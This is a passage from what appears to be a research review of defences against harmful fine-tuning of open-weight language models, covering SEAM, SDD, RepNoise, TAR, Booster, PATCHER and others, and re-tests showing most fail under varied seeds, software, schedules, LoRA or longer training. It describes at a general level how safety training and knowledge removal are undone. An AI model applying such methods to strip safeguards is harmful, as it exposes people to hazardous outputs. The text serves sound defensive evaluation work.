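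Wang and colleagues' default attack used 1,000 harmful examples in 250 steps, at five learning rates. Before the attack, the defended Llama-2-7B averaged 50.8% on four benchmarks of general ability, against 51.6% for the undefended model, and it learned new tasks about as well. After the attack at the highest learning rate, its score fell below 30%, which is close to random guessing on some of the benchmarks. When they left out the cosine term, attacks hardly affected general ability, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse.

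They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its ability exceeds 30%, and report that none of their main attacks compromised a model. In a harder test, they built the defence from seven kinds of harm and attacked with other kinds.

| Learning rate | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, ability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
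| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Highest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The weakest attack narrowly compromised the model by the paper's definition. At the second learning rate the model stayed both safe and capable, so the defence worked there by anchoring. The harmfulness scores of zero at higher learning rates may partly reflect incoherent answers, as RepNoise's lowest scores did. When harmful examples made up a fifth of an otherwise ordinary dataset, SEAM held harmfulness at 9.5%, against 76.6% without it, and ability stayed at 50.8%. The figures for this test show almost no loss of usefulness, although the paper describes a graceful loss. In these tests, the model collapsed only when the data were purely harmful and the learning rate was fairly high.

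An attacker could try to preserve the model's ordinary abilities during the attack. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood one such attack, which added a loss on ordinary tasks, but they leave to future work attacks designed specifically to get around the self-destruction. They have not tested SEAM on very large models.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, use training data alone to make harmful fine-tuning damage a model's general ability. Their Self-Degraded Defence pairs each harmful request with a good answer to something else, so that a question about killing someone might get instructions for making coffee. They argue that the model doesn't have to refuse, as long as it gives no harmful answer. An attacker's training has to make the harmful answer more likely than the model's existing one. If the existing answer is fluent and helpful, they reason, making it less likely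 will damage the model's general ability. They report that this damage occurs in their experiments, and that harmless fine-tuning leaves ability intact.

The reasoning has a gap, because fine-tuning lowers the probability of the coffee instructions as an answer to a question about killing but need not change their probability as an answer to a question about coffee. Chen and colleagues also prove that harmful fine-tuning reduces general accuracy for some parameter settings, but only in a much simplified model. Whether SDD's training reaches such a setting must be determined by experiment. The method also affects ordinary users, since someone who asks a harmful question gets an irrelevant answer and no explanation.

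### What these defences change about depth

None of the four templates includes token position. The harmful loss covers every token of a harmful answer, so in principle a penalty on its gradient protects the whole answer. The protection may be uneven in practice, because the harmful gradient is largest at the first few tokens. A regulariser that reduces the gradient's size, as Booster's does, would mostly affect those tokens, and the model's predictions for later tokens might stay as close to the base model's as before. Such a model could resist fine-tuning for longer than the deepened Llama and still continue a prefilled harmful answer. Testing these models with prefilling would show whether making alignment harder to remove by fine-tuning also makes it deeper.

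### A picture of the attacker fixed in advance

Each of these objectives requires the developer to assume, before release, what the attack will look like. Vaccine trains against shifts in the activations no larger than ρ, Booster against one short step along the harmful gradient, and TAR against a set of 64-step attacks on chosen data. SEAM doesn't simulate an attacker, but it makes the two gradients oppose each other only at the released weights and only for two chosen datasets. Zloczower and colleagues point out that nothing enforces these properties once an attacker starts to change the weights.

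Protection can extend to attacks longer than those simulated in training. TAR simulated attacks of 64 steps, and the resulting models resisted attacks of 500 steps fairly consistently. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations kept the attacker's loss high for longer, so a developer can delay an attacker more by using more computation.

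Another experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues shows that TAR's protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer anticipates. When attackers fine-tuned an early version on harmless data before turning to hazardous biology, its WMDP accuracy recovered to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the simulated set, accuracy recovered to only 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one by one. However, the early version had not protected against an attack left out of its training, and a developer cannot patch weights that other people have already downloaded. Li and colleagues found a related limit in their survey's experiments, where defences applied at one stage of a model's life rarely generalised to attacks at another.

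The premise that real fine-tuning will resemble the planned attack is more reasonable in hosted fine-tuning, the setting for which Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine and Booster, because the provider runs the training and can keep it close to that attack. Anyone with released weights can train differently, most simply by training for longer, as Zloczower and colleagues did in 72 runs against defended models.

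## Independent tests that change the conditions of the attack

The researchers who designed RepNoise and TAR also chose the attacks they tested them against. In a 2025 study of the durability of safeguards, Qi and colleagues repeated those attacks and changed one condition at a time. (Xiangyu Qi led this study with Boyi Wei, separately from his work with Panda on shallow alignment.)

The tests used models that the original teams had released. The RepNoise model was a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat meant to keep refusing harmful requests, and the TAR model was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct meant to have lost its knowledge of hazardous biology. The testers left out TAR's refusal version because its designers had claimed only a marginal benefit for it. The RepNoise results therefore measure compliance with harmful requests, while the TAR results measure accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.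 The new attacks were of the kinds that the original teams claimed their defences could withstand, and used similar amounts of computation.

### Random seeds

The original RepNoise evaluation had no randomness, because the code presented the attack data in the same order every time and the attacked model always output its most probable next token. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the original team's code, changing only one thing, which was to turn on shuffling.

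At the two higher learning rates of the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues had reported harmfulness scores of 0.10 to 0.13 for RepNoise and 0.72 to 0.74 for the undefended model. Some of the five new runs gave scores similar to those reported for RepNoise, but the worst score was almost as high as the undefended model's. Rosati and colleagues had also seen the defence fail with two of three seeds. All five new runs started from the same defended model, so the order of the attacker's data was enough to determine whether the defence worked.

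The result for TAR was similar. Its designers had reported that two of three attacks recovered no hazardous knowledge and that the third reached about 45%. Over five runs, each of the three attacks exceeded 60% at least once. The defended model scored 28.1% before any attack, and the original Llama 71.1%. The reported figures again lay within the range of the new ones, so they were not misreported, but a single run had not shown how widely the results varied.

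This variation helps the attacker, who can test every result and keep the best. Suppose an attack defeats a defence in three runs out of ten. A researcher who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing the defence hold, but an attacker who makes five attempts has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. The added cost is a small obstacle when each attempt is cheap.

### Training software and learning-rate schedule

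Rosati and colleagues wrote their own training program for the attack on RepNoise. Qi and colleagues replaced it with a widely used one from Hugging Face and kept the model, data and settings the same. The attack then succeeded far more consistently, and across five runs RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended model.

An error in the original program probably explains part of the difference. The program computed the loss on every token of a training example, including the request and the padding added to make examples equally long, so some of the attack's training went into predicting padding. The replacement computed the loss only on the answer. Changing the software also made attacks on TAR more stable and more successful.

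Another test of TAR changed only the learning-rate schedule of one of the original attacks. The original attack's results varied widely between runs, and it sometimes failed. With the new schedule, it recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

Qi and colleagues looked for the reason in the first few updates. When the original attacks began, the TAR model's gradients were extremely large and the loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model and so made the attack fail. Under the altered schedule, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. TAR's resistance may therefore depend on an unstable start to the attacker's training. If so, TAR slows the optimiser but leaves the hazardous knowledge in place.

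### The format of the questions

The standard WMDP test compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D as its next token. The first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored 24.0% on it, about the same as guessing. Adding the marker that normally opens a text raised the score to 39.8%.

Qi and colleagues then put the questions in Llama's ordinary chat format. The model now tended to answer in sentences that didn't begin with an answer letter, so they had people and GPT-4o read the answers and identify the chosen option. Accuracy was above 45% with either method, in tests they repeated three times. Nobody had retrained the model, so it had kept much of the knowledge that the standard test had suggested was missing.

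The format affects ordinary models too. The undefended Llama scored between 50.2% and 73.2% on the letter test, depending on the chat format and opening marker. Anyone who tests for missing knowledge in only one format can mistake a model that answers awkwardly for one that doesn't know the answer.

### Fine-tuning on other data

RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove harmful information. Qi and colleagues reason that if the information were gone, training on text that doesn't contain it could not bring it back.

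They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 examples with no harmful requests, either the identity-shifting data from 2023 or ordinary instructions that earlier research had found unusually damaging to safety. In five runs with each, tested on three benchmarks, the model largely went back to answering harmful requests, although Rosati and colleagues had claimed it resisted identity shifting.

For TAR, the harmless data were biology texts that its designers had wanted the model to remember. Fine-tuning on these alone also restored most of the accuracy on hazardous biology. This is only limited evidence that the hazardous knowledge had survived, because ordinary biology overlaps with the test, and economics texts had barely raised the score in the designers' own tests. But under some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on biology texts also restored accuracy in chemistry and computer security, and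 biology texts are very unlikely to have taught the model computer security. The better explanation is that the model still had much of the knowledge. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise conclude that current safeguards against fine-tuning do not eliminate the harmful knowledge that models acquire in pretraining.

### Errors in the evaluation and failures of the defence

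Some of the gap between the original results and the re-tests comes from how the original researchers ran their tests. The RepNoise evaluation had two more faults besides the loss error:

- Of the test questions, 75.3% also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it.
- BeaverTails contains several answers to the same question, some with conflicting safety labels. The researchers took single labels at face value, which may have let unsuitable examples into the data.

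Both the defender and the attacker trained on the test questions, and this overlap could favour either side. Qi and colleagues built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a test of 699 questions. Neither overlapped with the other or with the defence's training data. RepNoise again did no better than the undefended model, so its failure doesn't depend on the overlap. It doesn't depend on correcting the loss either, because RepNoise had already failed with some seeds in the original team's code.

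The main fault in TAR's evaluation was the library bug that kept the attack data in a fixed order. The way its designers summarised the results also hid the worst cases. Of the 28 attacks in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 were variants of fine-tuning on one biology dataset and only two used LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported that LoRA largely broke the defence, and the re-test confirmed it. But TAR's headline figure was an average over all the attacks, so the two LoRA attacks had little weight in it, even though an attacker would use whichever attack works.

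### What TAR cost in usefulness

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured how much TAR degrades a model mainly by its loss of general knowledge, which was 12.6 points for the biology model. Qi and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks and gave each model the better of two prompt formats. The table gives percentages.

| Benchmark | Undefended | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
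| General knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School maths | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The general-knowledge test only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. The other tasks require the model to write, and the TAR models often wrote nonsense. This explains how a model could lose 11 points on the general-knowledge test and nearly all its ability on another benchmark.

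The last two rows matter most for refusals. The designers trained these TAR models to withhold information about hazardous biology, but the models became more likely to answer other harmful requests, even before any attack. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training undid some of the models' earlier refusal training, much as harmless fine-tuning does.

### How the designers responded

After Qi and colleagues had finished re-testing the first TAR model, Tamirisa and colleagues released a second. They explained that biology texts had been included by mistake in the data meant to preserve the first model's general abilities. They asked Qi and colleagues to use the new model, and most of the re-test results for TAR come from it. Changing the question format did not expose the new model's knowledge, as it had with the first.

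Because of the repair, the new model often produced garbled text when answering 100 harmless biology questions, such as what enzymes are. Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when another language model, here GPT-2, assigns the text a lower probability. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR model's and 16.4 for the second's.

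Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, also claimed less in their later paper. According to Qi and colleagues, the preprint claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The published abstract claims it for "hundreds of steps". Tamirisa and colleagues still call TAR the first method to prove robust, but only under the evaluation they considered.

Qi and colleagues checked their versions of both methods with the original teams and credit Rosati with feedback on the manuscript. They acknowledge that both defences may still make attacks harder in some cases and that improved versions could work better.

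### TamperBench: a search for the strongest attack

Qi and colleagues varied a handful of settings by hand. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automated the search over settings and applied it to 21 open-weight models. Most came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. One used TAR, and the others used methods that train against disturbances of the model's activations or change how it represents harmful requests.

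The evaluation used nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless fine-tuning, to represent accidental tampering. Six used harmful fine-tuning, either direct, in another language, or combined with jailbreak-style framings. The ninth disturbed the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

They ran 40 trials for each model and each kind of fine-tuning. A search program chose each trial's settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training, based on earlier results. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They kept the most harmful trial among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

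At least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 in each of the 21 models. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The strongest attack was usually jailbreak-style, averaging 0.84 across all models, but direct harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker gains little from a more elaborate method.

Safety training seems to have had little lasting effect after the malicious attacks. The base and safety-trained versions of Llama-3-8B both refused about 10% of harmful requests, and the safety-trained one was slightly more harmful because its answers were a little more specific and convincing. In the Qwen3 family, however, the developer's further training did provide some resistance. In the 4-billion-parameter models, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.76 for the trained version and 0.84 for the base version, partly because the trained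 version refused more often.

### Which defences did best

Only two of the five released defences helped at all. CRL, which trains a model to group its representations of harmful requests together, reduced average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning. Under malicious attacks, average harmfulness was 0.85 both with CRL and without any defence.

TAR did best against malicious attacks. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, and the attacked models still refused 38% of harmful requests, against 10% without the defence. But before any attack it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, where the undefended model scored about 0.45. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. When a language model graded the answers by content, TAR's score rose to 0.24, still far below the others. The loss also complicates the comparison of harmfulness, because the 10% limit applies to each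 model's own starting score. An attacked TAR model could pass with about 0.16, when random guessing among ten options gives 0.10. It would comply with the attacker but have little ability, and the model available to honest users would be just as weak.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves, on three models of 8 billion parameters, with the settings recommended in the original papers. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving usefulness:

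- Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune, which trains selected neurons to refuse, came within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on average over the malicious attacks.
- TAR lowered the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.
- Targeted Vaccine, and a method called CTRL that rewrites the training data, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

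These results are stronger evidence about the recommended settings than about the methods. Plain training on the same data lowered MMLU-Pro scores by a similar amount, so CTRL itself may not be the cause. The researchers found no benefit from RSN-Tune even when they ran its designers' code.

They therefore also searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned these against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps with only 2% harmful data, which is closer to what a provider of hosted fine-tuning might face. Under this attack, the tuned Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. The tuned TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness ended at 0.82 or higher with every version of both methods. These results suggest that Booster can be useful in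 a hosted service, the setting its designers built it for, if the provider tunes it and harmful examples are rare.

In a smaller test of larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT after harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 against 0.81. Ji and colleagues' elasticity account would predict this, but larger models also write more capable answers, which raises their scores.

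Hossain and colleagues did not test RepNoise or any model trained on safety recovery examples. Their results are therefore evidence against several defences that act on a model's layers or simulate an attack, but do not show whether token depth is useful.

### Models with different kinds of safety training

A defence might do badly only because the safety training beneath it was weak. *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, NDSS 2025) compared three models whose developers had used different alignment strategies: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Beaver-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Attacks could greatly reduce refusals in all three while preserving ordinary performance. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers was the most effective attack, and training on a single harmful topic also made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests on others.

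The comparison shows that the weakness isn't limited to one developer's training method. But the three models were not chosen to differ in token depth, so the comparison can't establish whether deeper safety training would help.

Gong and colleagues also tested defences. Detoxification, which tries to erase harmful knowledge before release, made the original models less harmful but did not protect them from fine-tuning. Filters for harmful training data missed some examples, and those were enough to weaken refusals. The most effective defence repaired the model after the attack by training it until its activations on harmful requests were again close to the original model's. This requires no harmful answers as training data and still worked after several rounds of attack and repair, but only a provider that keeps control of the weights can use it.

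### What a fair test needs

Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and others, which found that designers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences withstand only several hundred when other people test them. Four requirements would remove much of this gap.

- **Several seeds.** Researchers should repeat each attack and report the worst result for the defence as well as the average.
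- **A search over settings.** Attackers will adjust their training until it works, so a test should do the same, with well-tested software. If the designers claim protection only against a narrower attack, they should specify it. Qi and colleagues compare this to a burglary rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.
- **An undefended comparison.** An undefended copy should go through the same attack, since a low score may only mean that the attack was weak.
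- **A measure of usefulness.** The test should cover the defended model before the attack and the attacked model afterwards, with tasks that require writing as well as choosing a letter.

The table compares six tests on these points.

| Test | Repeated runs | Attack settings | Undefended comparison | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Panda and colleagues, constrained fine-tuning | Three | Largely fixed | Yes | Before attack and after harmless training |
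| Rosati and colleagues, RepNoise | Three seeds, one attack | Several learning rates and data sizes | Yes | Before attack |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR | Data order fixed by a bug at first | 24 to 26 chosen attacks | Yes | Before and after attack |
| Qi and colleagues, re-tests | Five | A few variations | Yes | TAR only, before attack |
| Hossain and colleagues | No repeats of the same settings | 40 trials per fine-tuning attack | Yes | Before and after attack |
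| Zloczower and colleagues | One | Three learning rates | Yes | Throughout the attack |

None of the six fully meets all four requirements. Hossain and colleagues come closest, and their 40 trials partly make up for the lack of repeats, since a lucky run can appear among them. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination of six defences, four models and three learning rates once, for a total of 72 defended runs. They study the length of training, which they vary while holding the data and objective fixed.

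The other defence papers fall short in similar ways. Wang and colleagues compared SEAM with an undefended copy at five learning rates and measured ability after the attack, which covers much of the list. Huang and colleagues judged the usefulness of Vaccine and Booster mainly by accuracy on the customer's task, which could miss the kind of collapse found in TAR. Zloczower and colleagues note that the evaluations of Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise and TAR all prescribed the attacker's loss, optimiser, amount of data and range of settings.

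Qi, Panda and colleagues compared their deepened Llama with an undefended one, and it scored well on usefulness, but they used an attack of fixed size and did not search for a stronger one. A search can only find attacks at least as harmful as the one already tried, so a determined attacker could reach at least the deepened model's 55.2% on harmful examples. The undefended Llama was already at 88.9% and had little room to rise. A test that included a search would therefore be more likely to narrow the 33.7-point gap than to widen it.

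## Tests that continue the same fine-tuning for longer

Someone who holds a model's weights may be able to defeat a defence just by training for longer, without a new dataset or a better learning-rate schedule. Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of longer training on its own. They built each of six defences, from the fifteen in their survey, into four open-weight models and ran the same harmful fine-tuning attack on all of them. They recorded harmfulness and ability throughout the attack, whereas most earlier tests had reported a single stopping point.

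The idea comes from older research on adversarial inputs. Carlini and others advised in 2019 that anyone testing a defence should plot the attack's success against the number of steps and check that doubling the steps does not raise it. They could think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### The 72 attacks

The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Five of the defences were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. The sixth defence makes harmful answers unlikely and tries to keep them unlikely under small changes to the weights. Its designers had used it to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to harmful requests in general.

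Each attack consisted of three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, or 3,375 updates. The attacks used three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. Of the 84 runs, 72 were on defended models and the rest were on an undefended copy of each model. At 21 points in each run, the model answered 1,000 other harmful requests, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to someone with a harmful purpose. Ability was measured by average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

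In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. The undefended Llama-3.1 reached only 0.528 at the highest learning rate, so the average rise is a large part of what this attack can achieve. The count of 72 out of 72 is of limited use on its own, because it includes rises as small as 0.022, which would make little practical difference.

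### How to read a curve of harm against training

A defence delays an attack if the defended model reaches a given level of harmfulness later than the undefended one. In a hypothetical test, the undefended model might pass a harmfulness score of 0.3 after 1,000 examples and the defended model after 4,000, a fourfold delay at that level. If both models end up equally harmful, the defence has only delayed the attack.

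No experiment can show a lasting block or strong resistance, because every run ends. The runs here covered 27,000 examples, counting repeats. If the defended model in the invented case were still below 0.3 at the end, we could conclude only that the defence delays the attack by at least a factor of 27.

The ability scores show what the protection costs and who bears the cost. A model that is already less able at release is worse for every honest user. A model that loses ability only during harmful fine-tuning mainly costs the attacker. The attacker can also keep any version saved along the way, so what matters is the most harmful version that is still useful:

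best(T) = max { H(t) : t ≤ T and C(t) ≥ c }

Here H(t) is the model's harmfulness after t updates, C(t) is its ability, T is the length of the attack, and c is the lowest ability the attacker will accept. best(T) is the highest harmfulness among the versions with ability of at least c. A longer attack adds versions to choose from, so best(T) can rise with T but cannot fall. Judging a defence only by the final point of a curve can therefore make it look stronger than it is.

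### Four outcomes

On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, almost level with the undefended model's 0.528. Any benefit must therefore have been a delay, and probably a short one, because in most of the defended runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning, which may overstate how much the defences helped in these runs.

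The other cases depend on ability as well. The table gives results at the highest learning rate.

| Defended model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

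With Vaccine, Llama-2's harmfulness started at 0.013 and rose throughout the relevant range, while the model got better at the multiple-choice questions, so the attacker did not have to accept a less capable model. The model may have improved because Vaccine trains only on refusals, which could have lowered its ability before release, and further training of any kind then restored some of it.

CTRAP is supposed to make a model stop working when someone trains it on harmful data. On Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and ability fell by 0.073, or about 13%. That loss would just exceed the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues set for a successful attack, although they measured ability with a different benchmark. It is still far from a collapse, and an attacker would have a slightly weaker model that complies with harmful requests. An earlier version from the same run might have been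 within the limit.

Qwen3 with VAA came much closer to self-destruction, although VAA was not designed to cause it. By the end, the model's score on four-option questions was about what guessing would give. Its harmfulness had also fallen from its peak, probably because it could no longer write much that was useful. An attacker would have done better to stop before the model lost its ability.

Zephyr with VAA is the only combination in which the defence seems to block harmful fine-tuning. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. However, the defended model's ability was 0.425 at release, against 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so the defence had already lowered the model's score by more than a third. The low harmfulness has at least two possible explanations. VAA may have made refusals on this model very hard to remove, or it may have damaged the model so much that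 it could no longer learn to give useful answers of any kind. Fine-tuning the same model on a harmless task would help to distinguish these, since a damaged model should learn that task poorly too.

VAA also behaved differently on each model. It held on Zephyr, ruined Qwen3 under attack and made almost no difference to Llama-3.1's final harmfulness. A developer could not have predicted its effect on one model from its effect on another.

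### What the experiment leaves open

Each run used a single seed. In re-tests of RepNoise and TAR, the order of the attacker's data could determine whether a defence held, so any one of the 72 curves, including the one for VAA on Zephyr, could look different on a repeat. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appears across four models and six defences.

The attack used one dataset, one objective and three passes through 9,000 examples. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that a defence that survived it might fail under a longer attack. They also did not search for the strongest attack. Hossain and colleagues' search raised the scores of undefended models of similar size to 0.86 or more on a related scoring method, so a score near 0.5 here may not be the maximum for these models.

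The learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 updates, or about 2,700 examples, and 15 of the 21 measurements fall within that period. An attacker planning a short run would not raise the learning rate so slowly and might succeed with far fewer examples. The curves therefore do not show the smallest attack that works, but the comparison with the undefended copy is still fair because both followed the same schedule.

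The ability results may make the defences look better than they are. For four of the six defences, Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings partly by the model's score on the same 600 questions they later used in the test. Those questions are also multiple-choice, a format that had hidden most of the damage to the TAR models.

The experiment shows that six defences meant to prepare a model for an attack mostly fail when the attack continues. None of them trains a model to recover from a harmful opening, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about models with greater token depth. It also omits every defence that works by removing harmful information, including RepNoise.

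### How many examples it takes

No published study appears to have counted how many harmful examples or steps it takes to undo training on safety recovery examples. In the closest results, Zhang and colleagues' Gemma had mostly lost its ability to recover after 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and a RepNoise model regained hazardous biology knowledge in about 40 steps at most learning rates.

There is one such count for a related method, in *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The method uses two directions in a model's activations, one that is active when the model recognises harm and one that is active when it refuses. *HARC* found that some jailbreaks suppress one direction and leave the other active. The method trains the model so that both directions are active together, at the end of the request and over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Including the answer tokens gives the method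 some token depth, because it lets the model act on harm that it recognises only after it has started to answer.

The defence reduced the average success rate of jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B to less than a quarter of its original value. Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the defended model on harmful examples and measured the attack success rate every 20 steps. The protection was gone after roughly 160 examples, about as quickly as with ordinary refusal training.

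The same attack was also run on two other defences. Circuit breakers, which train a model to redirect its activations on harmful text at two layers, partially resisted the attack until about 400 examples. RepBend, which changes activations across all the layers, kept the attack success rate at zero, but the model already refused nearly everything, including harmless requests.

Chua and colleagues explain the order by how much of the model each defence changes. Their method, HARC, changes only a small part of the activations to preserve general ability, so an attacker has to disturb only that part to undo it. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on three defences, one of which left a barely usable model. The attack data may also have put HARC at a disadvantage, because they were the same harmful requests and answers that the researchers had used to find its directions. In any case,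 circuit breakers lasted only a few hundred examples longer. In Hossain and colleagues' search for the strongest attack, a released model with circuit breakers did no better than the undefended one.

Safety training that acts on a model's internal activations can also be more fragile than ordinary refusal training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models whose safety comes from training against probes of their activations. The researchers fine-tuned four such models for 75 updates on 400 conversations, and all four lost their safety even when every conversation was harmless. Harmfulness on a 0-to-1 scale rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one model and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has Meta's conventional refusal training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. These figures are averages over three seeds, so chance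 is an unlikely explanation. But Meta's safety training was presumably much more extensive than the researchers', which may explain part of the difference.

The rate of harmful answers can also level off very early in fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* used DPO to train a base version of Llama 3.1 until it answered none of the harmful test requests, then fine-tuned it on ordinary Alpaca instructions. The model answered 67.0% of the harmful requests after 100 examples and 67.9% after 5,000. A test that started at 100 examples would show a nearly flat line and miss the whole loss of safety, so a useful curve has to cover very small amounts of training as well as very large ones.

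### Simulating a longer attack

Simulating longer attacks before release helped TAR resist for longer, but it takes a lot of compute because TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update of the defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, which reduces this compute by reusing each simulated attack many times.

1. The software copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's is the attack vector, δ.
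2. It then trains the original model on safe answers for 1,000 steps, with the loss ½ L(θ + δ) + ½ L(θ), where θ is the weights and L is the loss on safe answers. The first term keeps the model safe after this particular attack, and the second keeps it safe without one.
3. It repeats both stages 15 times, with a new attack vector each time.

The researchers tested PATCHER mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with an attack of 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. They ran every attack with five seeds. The table gives the average share of harmful answers to requests from the AdvBench benchmark for each source of the attacker's harmful examples. PATCHER's own training used BeaverTails.

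| Safety training | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER cut the harm by about two thirds when the attack used data like PATCHER's own. Against Toxic-DPO, it was less than five points better than ordinary refusal training on this benchmark, a gap no larger than the variation between seeds. It did better on the two other benchmarks, reducing harm after the same attack by about 10 and 14 points. The older defences gave little or no benefit. TAR did so much worse than plain refusal training that the settings may not have suited a model this small. PATCHER's own designers ran the comparison.

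The method has a theoretical argument behind it that also shows its limit. To train the defence, the developer would ideally follow the gradient that best protects the model after the attacker's full run of T_test steps. In practice, the software uses a substitute from a simulated run of T_train steps. If the simulated run is no longer than the real one, the relative error σ of the substitute satisfies, for a small learning rate η,

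σ ≤ η × [ M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train) ] + smaller terms

M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term. But the first term grows with T_test even when the simulated and test attacks are equally long, and the attacker chooses T_test after the developer has published the weights. Because this is an upper bound, a large value doesn't prove that the defence fails, but the guarantee weakens as the attack gets longer.

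The experiments partly support this. PATCHER gave no reliable protection when the simulated attack had only 50 steps. Protection improved quickly as the researchers lengthened the simulation to 300 steps, but improved little beyond that. They suggest that simulated and real attacks diverge because they use different data, which longer simulation cannot correct. PATCHER's advantage also shrank as the attacker's dataset grew, which is another way to increase the attack budget and one that Zloczower and colleagues did not vary. PATCHER took a little over twice as long as ordinary refusal training.

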